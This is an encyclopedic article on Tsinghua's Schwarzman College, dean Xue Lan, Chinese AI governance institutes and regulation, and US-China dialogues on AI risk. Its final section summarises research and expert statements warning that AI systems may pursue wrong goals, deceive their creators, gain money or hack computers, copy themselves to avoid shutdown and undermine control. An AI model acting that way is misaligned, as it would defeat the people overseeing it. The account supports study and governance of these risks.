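# Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University and International AI Governance

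## The college: its founding, money, control and AI teaching, 2013 to 2026

Schwarzman College (苏世民书院) is a residential college of Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of China's leading universities. It opened in 2016 for the Schwarzman Scholars, who spend a year there on a fully funded master's programme in global affairs. It is named after Stephen A. Schwarzman, the American co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, who gave the first $100 million and led the campaign to raise the rest.

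The college comes up in discussions of AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence) largely because of its dean, Xue Lan. Schwarzman College's *薛 澜* (2022), a profile of the dean, also lists him as head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), director of its China Institute for Science and Technology Policy (CISTP) and chair of the national expert committee that advises the Chinese government on governing AI. These bodies are separate from one another and from the college, so Xue's work for one of them is not automatically the college's work, and judging whether the college is a hub of AI governance requires keeping them apart.

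### Founding and money

In 2010 Gu Binglin, then Tsinghua's president, asked Schwarzman for help with a programme for "global scholars". Schwarzman already sat on the advisory board of the university's School of Economics and Management. The idea went no further until 2012, when Chen Jining, the new president, met Schwarzman in Paris. Schwarzman set six conditions. The college would have its own building, students would travel and do field work across China, each would have a mentor, none would pay, the course would last one year instead of two or three, and the teaching would be in English. He wanted the programme to have the prestige of the Rhodes Scholarship, which brings students from abroad to Oxford. The two sides announced it in spring 2013 at the Great Hall of the People, the seat of China's legislature. The programme still meets all six conditions, so he shaped it as well as paying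 for it.

At first Schwarzman sought $200 million from other donors. The target rose several times, partly because Peking University, Tsinghua's main rival, announced a similar scheme called the Yenching Academy in 2014. By September 2018 the campaign had raised $578 million toward a goal of $600 million, including a little over $100 million from Schwarzman himself (Schwarzman Scholars, 2018). The endowment is meant to support up to 200 students a year in perpetuity.

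Every class for which figures are given here fell well short of 200 students. The first had 111, chosen from about 3,050 applicants, and the third, in 2018, had 135. For the class of 2026-27, Schwarzman Scholars (2026) announced 150 students from 40 countries and 83 universities. They were chosen from just over 5,800 applicants, the largest pool in the programme's history, an acceptance rate of about one in 39. Panels of chief executives, government leaders, university presidents and heads of non-profits interviewed close to 400 candidates. Roughly 40% of students come from the United States and 20% from China.

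Schwarzman's gift to Tsinghua was for a scholarship in global affairs. He later made two other large university gifts that were more explicitly related to AI. In October 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced $350 million from him toward a new college of computing. In June 2019 Oxford announced £150 million from him for a humanities centre that would include an Institute for Ethics in AI.

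The three institutions share a donor, but their practical links are limited and do not amount to a joint programme on AI. Schwarzman College reported that MIT's president, Rafael Reif, and members of MIT's governing board toured the Beijing college on 12 November 2018. Oxford was one of six foreign universities that helped design the original curriculum, according to Schwarzman Scholars' *A Curriculum for the 21st Century* (2022). The Rhodes Trust, which is based in Oxford but separate from the university's AI institute, helps to provide a leadership workshop at orientation, according to Schwarzman Scholars' *Program Experience*.

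### Who controls what

Tsinghua appoints the dean. The fullest account of the process covers the first change of dean, in August 2017. Schwarzman College reported that Tsinghua's university affairs meeting, a senior decision-making body, had discussed and approved the appointment. Cao Haixiang, deputy head of the university Communist Party committee's organisation department, which handles personnel, then announced it to the staff. The account does not mention Schwarzman's foundation. The new dean, Wang Youqiang, had served as Party secretary of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management and as a deputy secretary-general of the Hangzhou city Party committee. At the same meeting, the college's executive dean, Pan Qingzhong, praised the outgoing dean for following the national development strategy. All of this is normal for a Chinese public university, which means that American money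 did not take the college out of the ordinary system.

Summaries of the college's history tend to omit Wang's short tenure and go straight from its founding dean to Xue. The economist David Daokui Li was founding dean from 2013 to 2017, according to Schwarzman College's lecture notice *讲座预告| 李稻葵:中国如何看待自己和世界?* (2023). Wang was dean when the second class, of 126 students, began on 8 September 2017, as Schwarzman College recorded, and he was still dean at the graduation on 7 July 2018. Xue welcomed the next class on behalf of the faculty on 8 September 2018, in a speech that the college published as *薛澜院长在2018级新生开学典礼上的演讲* (Xue, 2018). He therefore took over in the summer of 2018, some days or weeks before the formal announcement in New York and Beijing on 13 September. Xue was still dean on 26 August 2026, when Times Higher Education interviewed him for *Have Schwarzman scholarships helped change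 views on China?* (2026).

The American side has its own chain of command, and an executive director heads the programme. According to the 2018 announcement, the dean would work with that director and other staff in New York and Beijing on everything from academics to student life. The signatures on Schwarzman College's *清华大学苏世民书院祝大家新年快乐!* (2025), a New Year greeting, broadly reflect this arrangement. Xue signed first, as dean, followed by Amy Stursberg, chief executive of the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation; Amy Celico, the programme's executive director; and then the college's executive dean, chief academic officer and associate dean.

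Admissions follow a similar pattern. Applicants with passports or permanent residence cards from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan apply earlier than everyone else and through a separate portal. The announcement of the 2026-27 class quotes Wyatt Bruton, a director of global admissions, and its Chinese version also quotes Liang Bing, the college's head of admissions. The two sides share the running of the programme, but Tsinghua awards the degree and formally chooses the dean.

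### Criticism and American scrutiny

Within weeks of the programme's announcement in 2013, press coverage raised the possibility of interference from Beijing. Later reporting linked the programme to the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that cultivates support among non-members in China and abroad. Critics of Western partnerships with Tsinghua also point to the university's defence research and question why American donors should add to its standing.

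Some of the Party's presence is on public record. Schwarzman College's *Degree Requirements for Master of Global Affairs* (2024) requires students from mainland China to earn three credits in "ideology and education courses" beyond those required of everyone. Chinese universities generally require such courses of mainland students, but the rule means that classmates on the same degree have different obligations. In April 2026 the programme held its first global reunion in Beijing, with more than 1,000 alumni, partners and donors. According to Schwarzman Scholars (2026), the speakers at the main ceremony included Yu Yingjie, head of the Party's education committee in Beijing. Tsinghua's Party secretary and officials from the ministries of education and foreign affairs also attended.

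The programme usually replies that contact is its purpose. Xue told Times Higher Education that education can still bring together talented people with different backgrounds and viewpoints, and that leaders need "a more nuanced understanding of China". Jesse Maikarfi, a Nigerian who graduated in 2026, said he had previously seen the world only as the West describes it, but was not judging which of the perspectives he met were right. Such testimony is evidence of what students took away. It does not answer the complaint about the institution, since a student can have an open-minded year at a college whose dean answers to a Party-led university. It also does not show whether teachers or mainland students hold back in class, where a limit on academic freedom would have its effect.

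The programme's subject matter is a better answer to the defence question. The endowment pays for scholarships for a master's in global affairs, a degree close to public policy and an unlikely route for passing technology to a weapons laboratory. This does not answer the objection that the gift lends prestige to the wider university.

American security agencies have taken an interest in students who go to China, although the best-documented case concerns the rival Yenching Academy. ChinaFile's *Why Is the FBI Investigating Americans Who Study in China?* (2019) noted that over two years the FBI had questioned at least five Americans who had studied there, to learn whether Chinese intelligence had co-opted them. The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students’ careers?* (November 2026) reported American students and educators as saying that fears about future security clearances were still putting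 some young people off studying in China. Schwarzman Scholars has received a record 5,800 applications, but that figure covers the whole world and could easily hide a fall among Americans who hope for government careers.

### AI in the curriculum

Under the 2024-25 rules, students need at least 28 credits to graduate. Ten come from core courses on China's reforms since the late 1970s, global affairs and leadership. Eight come from electives, two from language study, three from a capstone project, and five from experiential learning, which includes a week-long field trip. AI appears in two places on the college's course pages.

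Schwarzman College's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a course that covers the history, nature and future of AI from the standpoint of philosophy and ethics, as well as how AI is governed. The topics include surveillance, large AI models, brain-computer interfaces, driverless cars, military AI, arms control and digital humans. Students give public presentations and join discussions. One stated aim, notable for a general course in a policy degree, is to prevent "potential and existential risks, both technically and socially". Existential risks are those that threaten the survival of humanity. Surveillance and military AI are sensitive subjects to teach in Beijing, and a list of topics cannot show how candidly a class discusses them.

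In January 2025, Schwarzman College's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (EGAI)* (2025) listed the course as an elective in a series on the frontiers of industry. By September 2025 the college had moved it to a group of courses on professional ethics, and Schwarzman Scholars' *Professional Ethics*, on the programme's American website, lists it under the same heading. The move could matter if students must take a course from the ethics group. The 2024-25 rules contain no such requirement, but they predate the regrouping. Even if such a requirement now exists, the AI course is only one option in the group, alongside Schwarzman College's *Ethical Thinking in Public Affairs* (2025) and *Business Ethics* (2025).

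Neither version of the course description names a teacher or a credit value. One credit is a reasonable guess, since the other two ethics courses carry one each. BrainCog's *Philosophy and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a course given elsewhere, contains several of the same sentences almost word for word. The two texts very probably share an origin, which hints at who teaches the Tsinghua course but does not establish it.

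AI also appears in the core curriculum. Schwarzman College's *Governing Emerging Global Challenges* (2025) describes a two-part module. The first part covers debates in international relations about systemic risk, global leadership and the reform of international institutions, with special attention to China's growing role. The second covers three "frontier realms": climate change and the environment, AI ethics and regulation, and outer space. The module ends with a student-led debate on how the three intersect.

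AI's share of the degree can only be estimated. If the two parts of the module take equal time and the three frontier topics divide the second part evenly, AI fills a sixth of the module. The whole global affairs requirement is worth three of the degree's 28 credits, so even if this module made up all of it, AI would account for half a credit, or a little under 2% of the degree. For a student who also takes the one-credit AI ethics course, the share rises to about 5%. It would be 12.5% if that course were worth three credits.

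These figures leave out whatever else a student chooses. According to the 2022 account of the curriculum, the college offered around 40 courses a year, five or six of them new, and electives already explored AI. Schwarzman Scholars' *Global Affairs* notes that students may also take courses from Tsinghua's other English-language master's programmes, including law, public policy and international relations. A student who chose AI policy electives and a capstone on the subject could go well past 12.5%, while one with no interest in it could graduate after only a few class sessions on it.

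### Alumni and events

More than 1,300 people have completed the programme. Its report on the 2026 reunion lists their fields as business, government, law, energy, sustainability, healthcare, technology and the arts, without giving numbers for any field. Xue told Times Higher Education that most of the Chinese graduates go on to work in China, and that between 5% and 10% of the international graduates stay there for further study or work. Neither source gives the number of graduates who work on AI policy, in AI laboratories or on technology governance more broadly. Examples of individual graduates would not show how common such careers are, because any selective programme of this size will have some graduates in a field as large as AI. Calculating the proportion would require career data for all the graduates, or for a fair sample.

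The programme's publicity does not suggest that AI is central to its recruitment. When it announced the class of 2026-27, it highlighted sixteen kinds of achievement, including a clean-energy start-up, a policy post in Thailand's parliament, a project manager's job in China's Ministry of Commerce and several Guinness World Records. None of the descriptions mentions AI. This is weak evidence, because the list was chosen to show variety and an unnamed "rising scientist" on it may work in any field, including AI.

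The college has also been a venue for talks on AI. On 22 May 2025 it was due to host Fabrizio Hochschild-Drummond, a former UN under-secretary-general, for a conversation advertised as *International AI Governance*. The sign-up page was for students, faculty and staff of Tsinghua and Peking University.

An earlier event in the same basement hall shows more clearly how the college fits in with Xue's other work. On 27 September 2018, two weeks after his appointment was announced, the college planned a symposium to launch the English edition of a report on AI development in China, which compared the country with developed countries on technology, markets, policy and social impact. The notice for it, Schwarzman College's *中国人工智能发展报告2018发布暨高端国际对话会* (2018), listed Xue to present the report, followed by a panel with the head of Siemens in China, the head of Hitachi's Chinese research company and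 a vice-president of Microsoft Research Asia. The organisers also hoped to include someone from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. Schwarzman Scholars co-sponsored the event with CISTP and the School of Public Policy and Management, which Xue had led until that year. CISTP provided the research, and the college supplied the hall and an international setting.

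## Xue Lan and Tsinghua's AI governance institutes, 2018 to 2022

### From science policy to AI

Xue came to AI from studying how governments manage technology. According to Brookings, the American think tank where he is a non-resident fellow, he earned his first degree at an optics institute in Changchun and two master's degrees at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. He received a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, then taught at George Washington University until 1996, when he returned to China and joined Tsinghua. He helped run its School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018 and became the school's dean in 2008, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025).

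Xue's research covers science and innovation policy, global governance and crisis management. Crisis management deals with decisions that governments must make before they have full information, a difficulty that recurs throughout his later work on AI.

CISTP's *China AI Development Report 2018*, whose English edition the college had planned to launch that September, was an early product of Xue's turn to AI. The researchers mostly counted papers, patents, companies and money. They valued China's AI industry at 23.7 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) in 2017 and expected it to grow by 75% in 2018, according to China Daily's *China's AI industry gains momentum*. They found that China led the world in AI papers, including highly cited ones, and had attracted 60% of global AI investment since 2013. China also held slightly more AI patents than the United States or Japan, according to Mondaq's *China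 busy in mapping AI patents*, but had 1,011 AI companies compared with 2,028 in the United States.

If the investment and company figures cover the same kinds of firm, the average Chinese AI company had raised at least three times as much as the average American one. A few very large deals could explain the gap, in which case the 60% figure is a poor measure of the industry's breadth.

Counts of this kind also measure volume better than quality, as Xue later acknowledged. In an April 2024 speech translated by Geopolitechs (2024), he noted that China had more than 130 large language models. He added that many were thin wrappers around foreign open-source models and that the gap with the United States had widened.

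### The 2019 principles and the 2021 norms

In early 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up the national expert committee, with Xue as chairman, to recommend policies on AI and find areas for international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists seven members. Five, including Xue, came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the other two came from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition developer Megvii.

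On 17 June 2019 the committee published its *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. There are eight:

1. Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve the common good and respect human rights, and nobody should abuse it.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusivity and sharing: AI should narrow regional and digital divides, without monopolies over data or platforms.
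4. Privacy: people should know about the use of their personal information, have a choice in it and be able to withdraw consent.
5. Security and control: systems should become more transparent, explainable and reliable, and people should be able to audit and supervise them.
6. Shared responsibility: developers, users and others should each have defined duties, and the public should hear about possible risks.
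7. Open collaboration: countries should work toward common standards while respecting one another's approaches.
8. Agile governance: authorities should find and resolve risks as AI develops, and should study in advance the risks of more powerful systems.

The principles address everyone involved in developing AI, but they are not binding because the text contains no penalties and names no enforcer. AGORA, a database of AI policies, therefore classes them as "aspirational" in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

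Jane Zhang interviewed Xue the same year for *Privacy vs social good* and asked him about facial recognition in public places. He replied that cameras help to find pickpockets and lost children in crowded Chinese cities, and that people should not rush to judge which country is right. His position is compatible with the fourth principle only if a public benefit can override a person's right to choose, and the principle leaves open when it should.

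The committee's second document, the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* of 25 September 2021, is more detailed, with six basic requirements (human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, accountability, and ethical education) and another 18 for particular activities. The norms cover people and institutions that manage, develop, supply or use AI, according to *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. "Management" includes making policy and supervising others, so the norms apply to government as well as companies.

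The section on controllability has the most specific demands. People should be able to refuse a service that uses AI, stop interacting with it at any time and shut the system down, and humans should remain ultimately responsible for what it does. CSET notes that the committee did not specify any means of enforcement or punishment.

Binding rules came from elsewhere in the government. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) identifies the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, as the clear leader in AI regulation. In August 2021, a month before the norms appeared, the agency published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. The final version, issued that December with three other agencies, gave users a legal right to turn such recommendations off. Xue's committee advises a different ministry,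 so it worked outside the main AI regulator.

Xue chaired the committee, but both documents were collective work, so his personal contribution is hard to measure. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written suggestions for the committee's first meeting, and Zhang Zhihao (2019) reported in *New principles in place for future AI growth* that the principles went through several rounds of consultation. The eighth principle, on agile governance, is the most likely to reflect Xue's influence, because he has promoted the idea ever since.

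### Agile governance

Xue helped bring the term "agile governance" into Chinese policy and give it a specific meaning, but he did not coin it. Jerry Jie Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* traces it to a white paper that the World Economic Forum published in January 2018.

Xue starts from what scholars call the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules for it. Regulators normally study a subject thoroughly, consult experts and affected groups, and then issue a comprehensive rule. Xue told Kaiser Kuo in the podcast interview *Agile Governance* (2026) that by then the technology has changed. He thinks AI is harder to regulate than biotechnology because leading models change within months or weeks and AI affects almost every part of the economy.

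He summarised his remedy for the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, in an exchange that appears in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). First, regulators should act early, accept that a rule will have gaps and update it later. Second, government and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on risks together. Third, officials should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

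The second part rests on Xue's claim, made in his 2024 talks, that companies do not know what worries the government most and the government does not know what risks a new technology may bring. Each therefore needs information from the other. That need also explains the third part, since a company has little reason to report a fault if doing so brings a large fine. The reasoning applies much less well to criminals and other deliberate misusers, who will not cooperate. Xue recognised a version of this difficulty when he observed that misusing AI is cheap while preventing misuse is expensive.

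China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) show how this can work. On 25 November 2022, regulators completed a regulation on "deep synthesis", aimed mainly at deepfakes. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The regulation technically covered most chatbots, but the Cyberspace Administration judged it inadequate and published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023.

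That draft required both training data and output to be "true and accurate". Sheehan called this a potentially insurmountable hurdle, because chatbots routinely make things up. Xue gave the example of ChatGPT, which may invent the words of Tsinghua's anthem when asked for them and confuse Tsinghua with Peking University.

Seven government bodies issued the final measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Providers now had to take effective steps to improve accuracy, where the draft had required them to guarantee it. The measures also exempted systems not offered to the public in China. Sheehan judged the result "significantly less restrictive". The measures kept one strict requirement, that a service capable of shaping public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Developers had registered 117 models by April 2024.

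The episode fits the first part of Xue's remedy well. Regulators responded within five months of ChatGPT's release, corrected an unworkable demand three months later, and reused the algorithm registry they had built for recommendation systems. It fits the third part less well, because compulsory approval before launch is much more than a nudge. Sheehan found that controlling information was a central aim of all three regulations, which suggests that Chinese regulators are flexible about technical performance and much less flexible about political content. Xue's part in these measures is unclear. Sheehan lists I-AIIG among the think tanks that feed into Chinese rulemaking, but that doesn't show that Xue or the institute drafted any particular rule.

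Critics object that agile rules can be too weak. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues that the 2023 measures give the Chinese public little protection and serve largely to signal support for the industry. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has reasons not to be strict. She warns that leniency could let regulation fall behind and lead to accidents or even disasters.

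Others worry about unpredictability. Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, a legal study of China's "inclusive and prudent" regulation of the digital economy, supports flexible rules but finds that they easily create uncertainty. A government that can relax a rule in three months can also tighten one that quickly. During China's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, for example, officials imposed penalties unusually quickly, and Zhang writes that the erratic policy frightened investors away from consumer technology.

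Xue replies to the charge of weakness that agile governance is meant to do the same job as ordinary governance by faster means, and that it keeps punishment for clear dangers. This is reasonable, but much depends on who decides what counts as a clear danger. In China that is the government, whose incentives Zhang questions. The approach also assumes that society can survive the first mistake and correct the rule afterwards, which may be false for the most serious risks. Xue seems to accept this. In an interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), he called advance preparation essential and said that past experience would not be enough.

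He has conceded more on predictability. In his April 2024 speech he said China still had to build a "predictable, inclusive, prudent and agile" framework, and that worries about unstable capital-market policy were one cause of short-sighted investment. *人工智能敏捷治理实践* (Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao Jing, 2024), a paper on putting agile governance into practice, offers a partial solution. It sorts AI applications into classes by the characteristics of each industry and matches each class with a set of policy tools from which a regulator would choose. Companies could then at least anticipate the kind of treatment they would receive if officials kept to the scheme, though the scheme cannot guarantee that they would.

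### I-AIIG and its work

Tsinghua approved I-AIIG in April 2020, between the committee's two documents. I-AIIG describes itself as a university-level research institution that studies global AI governance and provides "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in it. Its purpose is therefore national as well as academic, which is relevant when judging its recommendations.

Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, chairs the institute's academic committee. According to I-AIIG's *Academic Committee*, the other members include Ya-Qin Zhang, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a prominent advocate of AI safety. These members give the institute technical standing and international contacts, but they do not necessarily endorse its reports.

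I-AIIG's overview names no funder and gives no budget. Its Chinese website has separate headings for government projects and company projects, which suggests that the institute works for both. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, co-organised one of the institute's meetings in July 2026, according to I-AIIG's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026). This shows a working relationship, but not that Huawei funds the institute.

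The institute's early publications, listed in I-AIIG's *Research Reports*, include an April 2021 study of how China used AI against Covid-19, a subject close to Xue's background in crisis management. The institute's policy views are easier to see in *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (2024), its report with the Chinese technology company Alibaba on global AI governance and China's approach to it. Two Alibaba employees and two I-AIIG researchers wrote the report, and I-AIIG's two vice deans reviewed it.

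They recommend a scientific body under the United Nations, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to assess AI and advise governments. They also want countries to share computing power and multilingual data, and to negotiate mutual recognition of safety evaluations so that developers do not have to repeat them in every market. They advise patience on regulation because they believe that governments can mistake possible risks for present ones and regulate too early, and that failing to develop is the greatest risk.

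That last claim fits poorly with the report's own warning that a loss of control over advanced AI could be catastrophic. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models that the report praises in a special panel, would also benefit from lighter regulation and open foreign markets. Its interest does not make the recommendations wrong, and the proposal for a scientific body does not particularly favour Alibaba. But the case against early regulation would be more convincing if it came from authors with less at stake.

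One of the two reviewers, Liang Zheng, is a professor at the School of Public Policy and Management and has written much of the institute's work on regulation. In 2022 he published a paper with Pang Zhenjing and Xue on how thinking about AI governance should change. In 2023 he co-wrote a book with Xue and others on governance frameworks and an article with He Jiang on the problems ChatGPT raises.

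The report that Liang reviewed divides regulation into two types. "Horizontal" rules apply across industries and in China concentrate on data and algorithms, including the requirement to register certain algorithms with the state. "Vertical" rules cover particular uses, such as medical AI, self-driving cars and facial recognition. This division helps explain why China could regulate AI extensively without one comprehensive AI law. But one product may fall under several rules at once, so the system relies on the coordination among agencies that the report recommends.

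I-AIIG's most regular international activity is its International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. Tsinghua University (2020) reported that the first forum opened on 18 December 2020 with support from the United Nations Development Programme. The 2025 forum, the latest for which I-AIIG had published results by October 2026, was held at the University of Melbourne that November. According to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025), the theme was "Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits?" and the co-hosts were Tsinghua, Melbourne, the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

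Xue chaired the plenary session of the two-day event, which nearly 100 experts attended, according to Tsinghua University. The move from a Tsinghua event to one with four host universities is good evidence that foreign academics value the forum. Showing that it influenced policy would require examples of governments or companies that changed their policies because of it.

### How the Tsinghua bodies fit together

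| Body | Main task | People | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzman College | Teaching a one-year master's in global affairs | Xue as dean, with American and Chinese programme staff | Tsinghua, which appoints the dean; an American foundation helps to run the programme |
| I-AIIG | Research and advice on international AI governance | Xue as dean, two vice deans, researchers, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students | Tsinghua, as a university-level institute |
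| CISTP | Research on science and technology policy | Xue as director, Liang as a deputy director | Tsinghua |
| CISS | Security policy and dialogue with foreign experts | Its own directors, with Xue on the academic committee | Tsinghua |

The three research bodies share senior members. Liang is a vice dean of I-AIIG and a deputy director of CISTP, while I-AIIG's other vice dean, Xiao Qian, is a deputy director of CISS. CISS's *XUE Lan* lists Xue as a member of that centre's academic committee. Ideas and invitations can therefore pass easily among the three. The national expert committee is separate from them because it advises a ministry.

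The college has no comparable link with I-AIIG. The college's dean also heads I-AIIG, but neither of I-AIIG's vice deans holds a listed post at the college, and I-AIIG's overview does not mention the college. I-AIIG's home page links to CISS, CISTP and the Institute for AI Industry Research, but not to the college. The shared dean is the only formal connection in the public evidence, though the two could cooperate informally or under an unpublished agreement.

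## Extreme AI risks and unofficial talks with the West, from 2023

### The CISS-Brookings dialogue

When governments began to discuss catastrophic AI risks in 2023, CISS had already spent four years talking to Americans about military AI. It began a track-two dialogue with Brookings in October 2019. Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not negotiate for their governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the first three rounds with John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan. According to the South China Morning Post, they discussed which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons, and how to regulate them.

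The two sides met regularly in neutral countries with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a CISS report by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026).

Early on, participants found that they could not understand each other's views precisely without agreed meanings for basic terms, as Brookings (2025) recounted at a public event. Each side therefore wrote its own glossary. Brookings (2024) published the American one on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. China Daily overstated the agreement by calling the result a "shared glossary". Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told the newspaper that the aim was to understand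 why the two sides define terms differently.

The dialogue began with battlefield AI, and the first American glossary dealt mainly with weapons, command and human control. The dialogue later expanded to include the most extreme risks. At its 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 risk terms and defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Judging by their order in the text, the nine include catastrophic risk, existential risk, loss of control and strategic stability.

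The American experts count an event as an existential risk if it would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. The usual threshold, a threat to human survival, is much higher, so two experts could agree that AI poses an existential risk and mean very different things.

The dialogue has also produced joint writing, including *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson and other members of both delegations.

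Xiao Qian, who holds senior posts at both CISS and I-AIIG, is the clearest link between the dialogue and Xue's institute. In 2026 she appeared at a UN conference in Geneva as the Chinese counterpart of R. David Edelman, an American participant. In her essay in the CISS report, she argues that as AI becomes more autonomous and opaque, governments may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. She proposes channels for communicating about major AI incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Both governments would benefit from avoiding an accidental war, even if they distrust each other. But Xiao does not explain how a government that receives a warning would decide whether to believe it.

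Xue's own ties to CISS and Brookings do not make him a participant, or the dialogue a project of Schwarzman College.

### The argument about extreme risks

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which Xue wrote with 24 coauthors, is his best-known contribution to the debate on extreme risks. A first version came out in October 2023, and *Science* published the paper on 20 May 2024. Coauthors Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were also at Tsinghua. Xue listed I-AIIG as his affiliation, not the college.

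The argument starts with training, in which developers reward an AI system for behaviour that only approximates what they want, using data that cannot cover every situation. A capable system may therefore learn the wrong goal, or behave badly in untested situations. If it can also act on its own, it might pursue that goal by gaining people's trust, acquiring money, breaking into computers or copying itself across servers, which could make it very difficult to stop.

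People might also hand over control voluntarily. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, a company or army that checks the AI's decisions could lose to a rival that does not. Bengio and colleagues warn that the result could be an irreversible loss of control and, at worst, human extinction. They also discuss terrorism, mass manipulation, automated warfare and greater inequality.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. It calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

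Under the plan, governments would create expert regulators with the power to act quickly. These regulators would require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors deep access to the most advanced systems. They would also be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Companies would have to present a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that their plans keep risks acceptably low. Until regulation was ready, companies would make "if-then" commitments to take specific precautions if their systems showed specific dangerous abilities.

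The plan partly fits Xue's agile governance. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed, so regulators would not have to write a new law each time. But making developers prove safety in advance is much stricter than the nudges Xue usually recommends. He makes an exception for clear dangers, but it covers this requirement only if strong evidence of a future danger can count as a clear danger.

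The paper's description of AI as having limited autonomy is now out of date, and its concern about hacking looks well founded. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reported that the American developer Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. The earlier paper's larger forecast, an irreversible loss of control over AI, has not come true.

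The paper's demands have had mixed results. On 21 May 2024, the day after *Science* published it, 16 companies at the AI summit in Seoul promised to set risk thresholds and explain what they would do if their models approached them. This closely resembles an if-then commitment, though some companies already had such policies. According to the IISD summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a few jurisdictions were turning some risk-management practices into legal requirements, but technical safeguards still had significant limitations. The request for a third of research budgets seems to have had much less success, and later statements by many of the same scientists gradually dropped the figure.

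### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Those statements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, Zhang, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The 19 signatories of its statement wanted governments to register AI models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and require independent audits, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They also asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If a system crossed an agreed red line, people would have to shut down every copy immediately. That would be very hard to enforce for open models, which anyone can download and keep.

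The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, made the red lines specific. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed a statement under which no AI system should:

- replicate or improve itself autonomously;
- seek power;
- help people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks;
- deceive its creators.

In Venice that September, the scientists considered the institutions needed to enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes international agreements for emergencies, safety cases for models above set thresholds, and research on verification. Verification is a central problem in any treaty between rivals, since each country needs to know whether the other is keeping its word. Possible methods include independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories asked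 for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending, rather than a third of research budgets.

The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 focused on deception. The signatories said that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for safety evaluations before release, monitoring afterwards, red lines that an international body could help verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. The first four statements share several leading signatories, so their agreement does not independently confirm each warning.

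The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, concerned the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in both languages. The signatories expected people with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted a legal agreement, rather than only voluntary promises, that would require testing before release and delays where necessary. For biology, they recommended mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and related materials, and removing dangerous information from the data used to train open models. They gave no target for safety spending.

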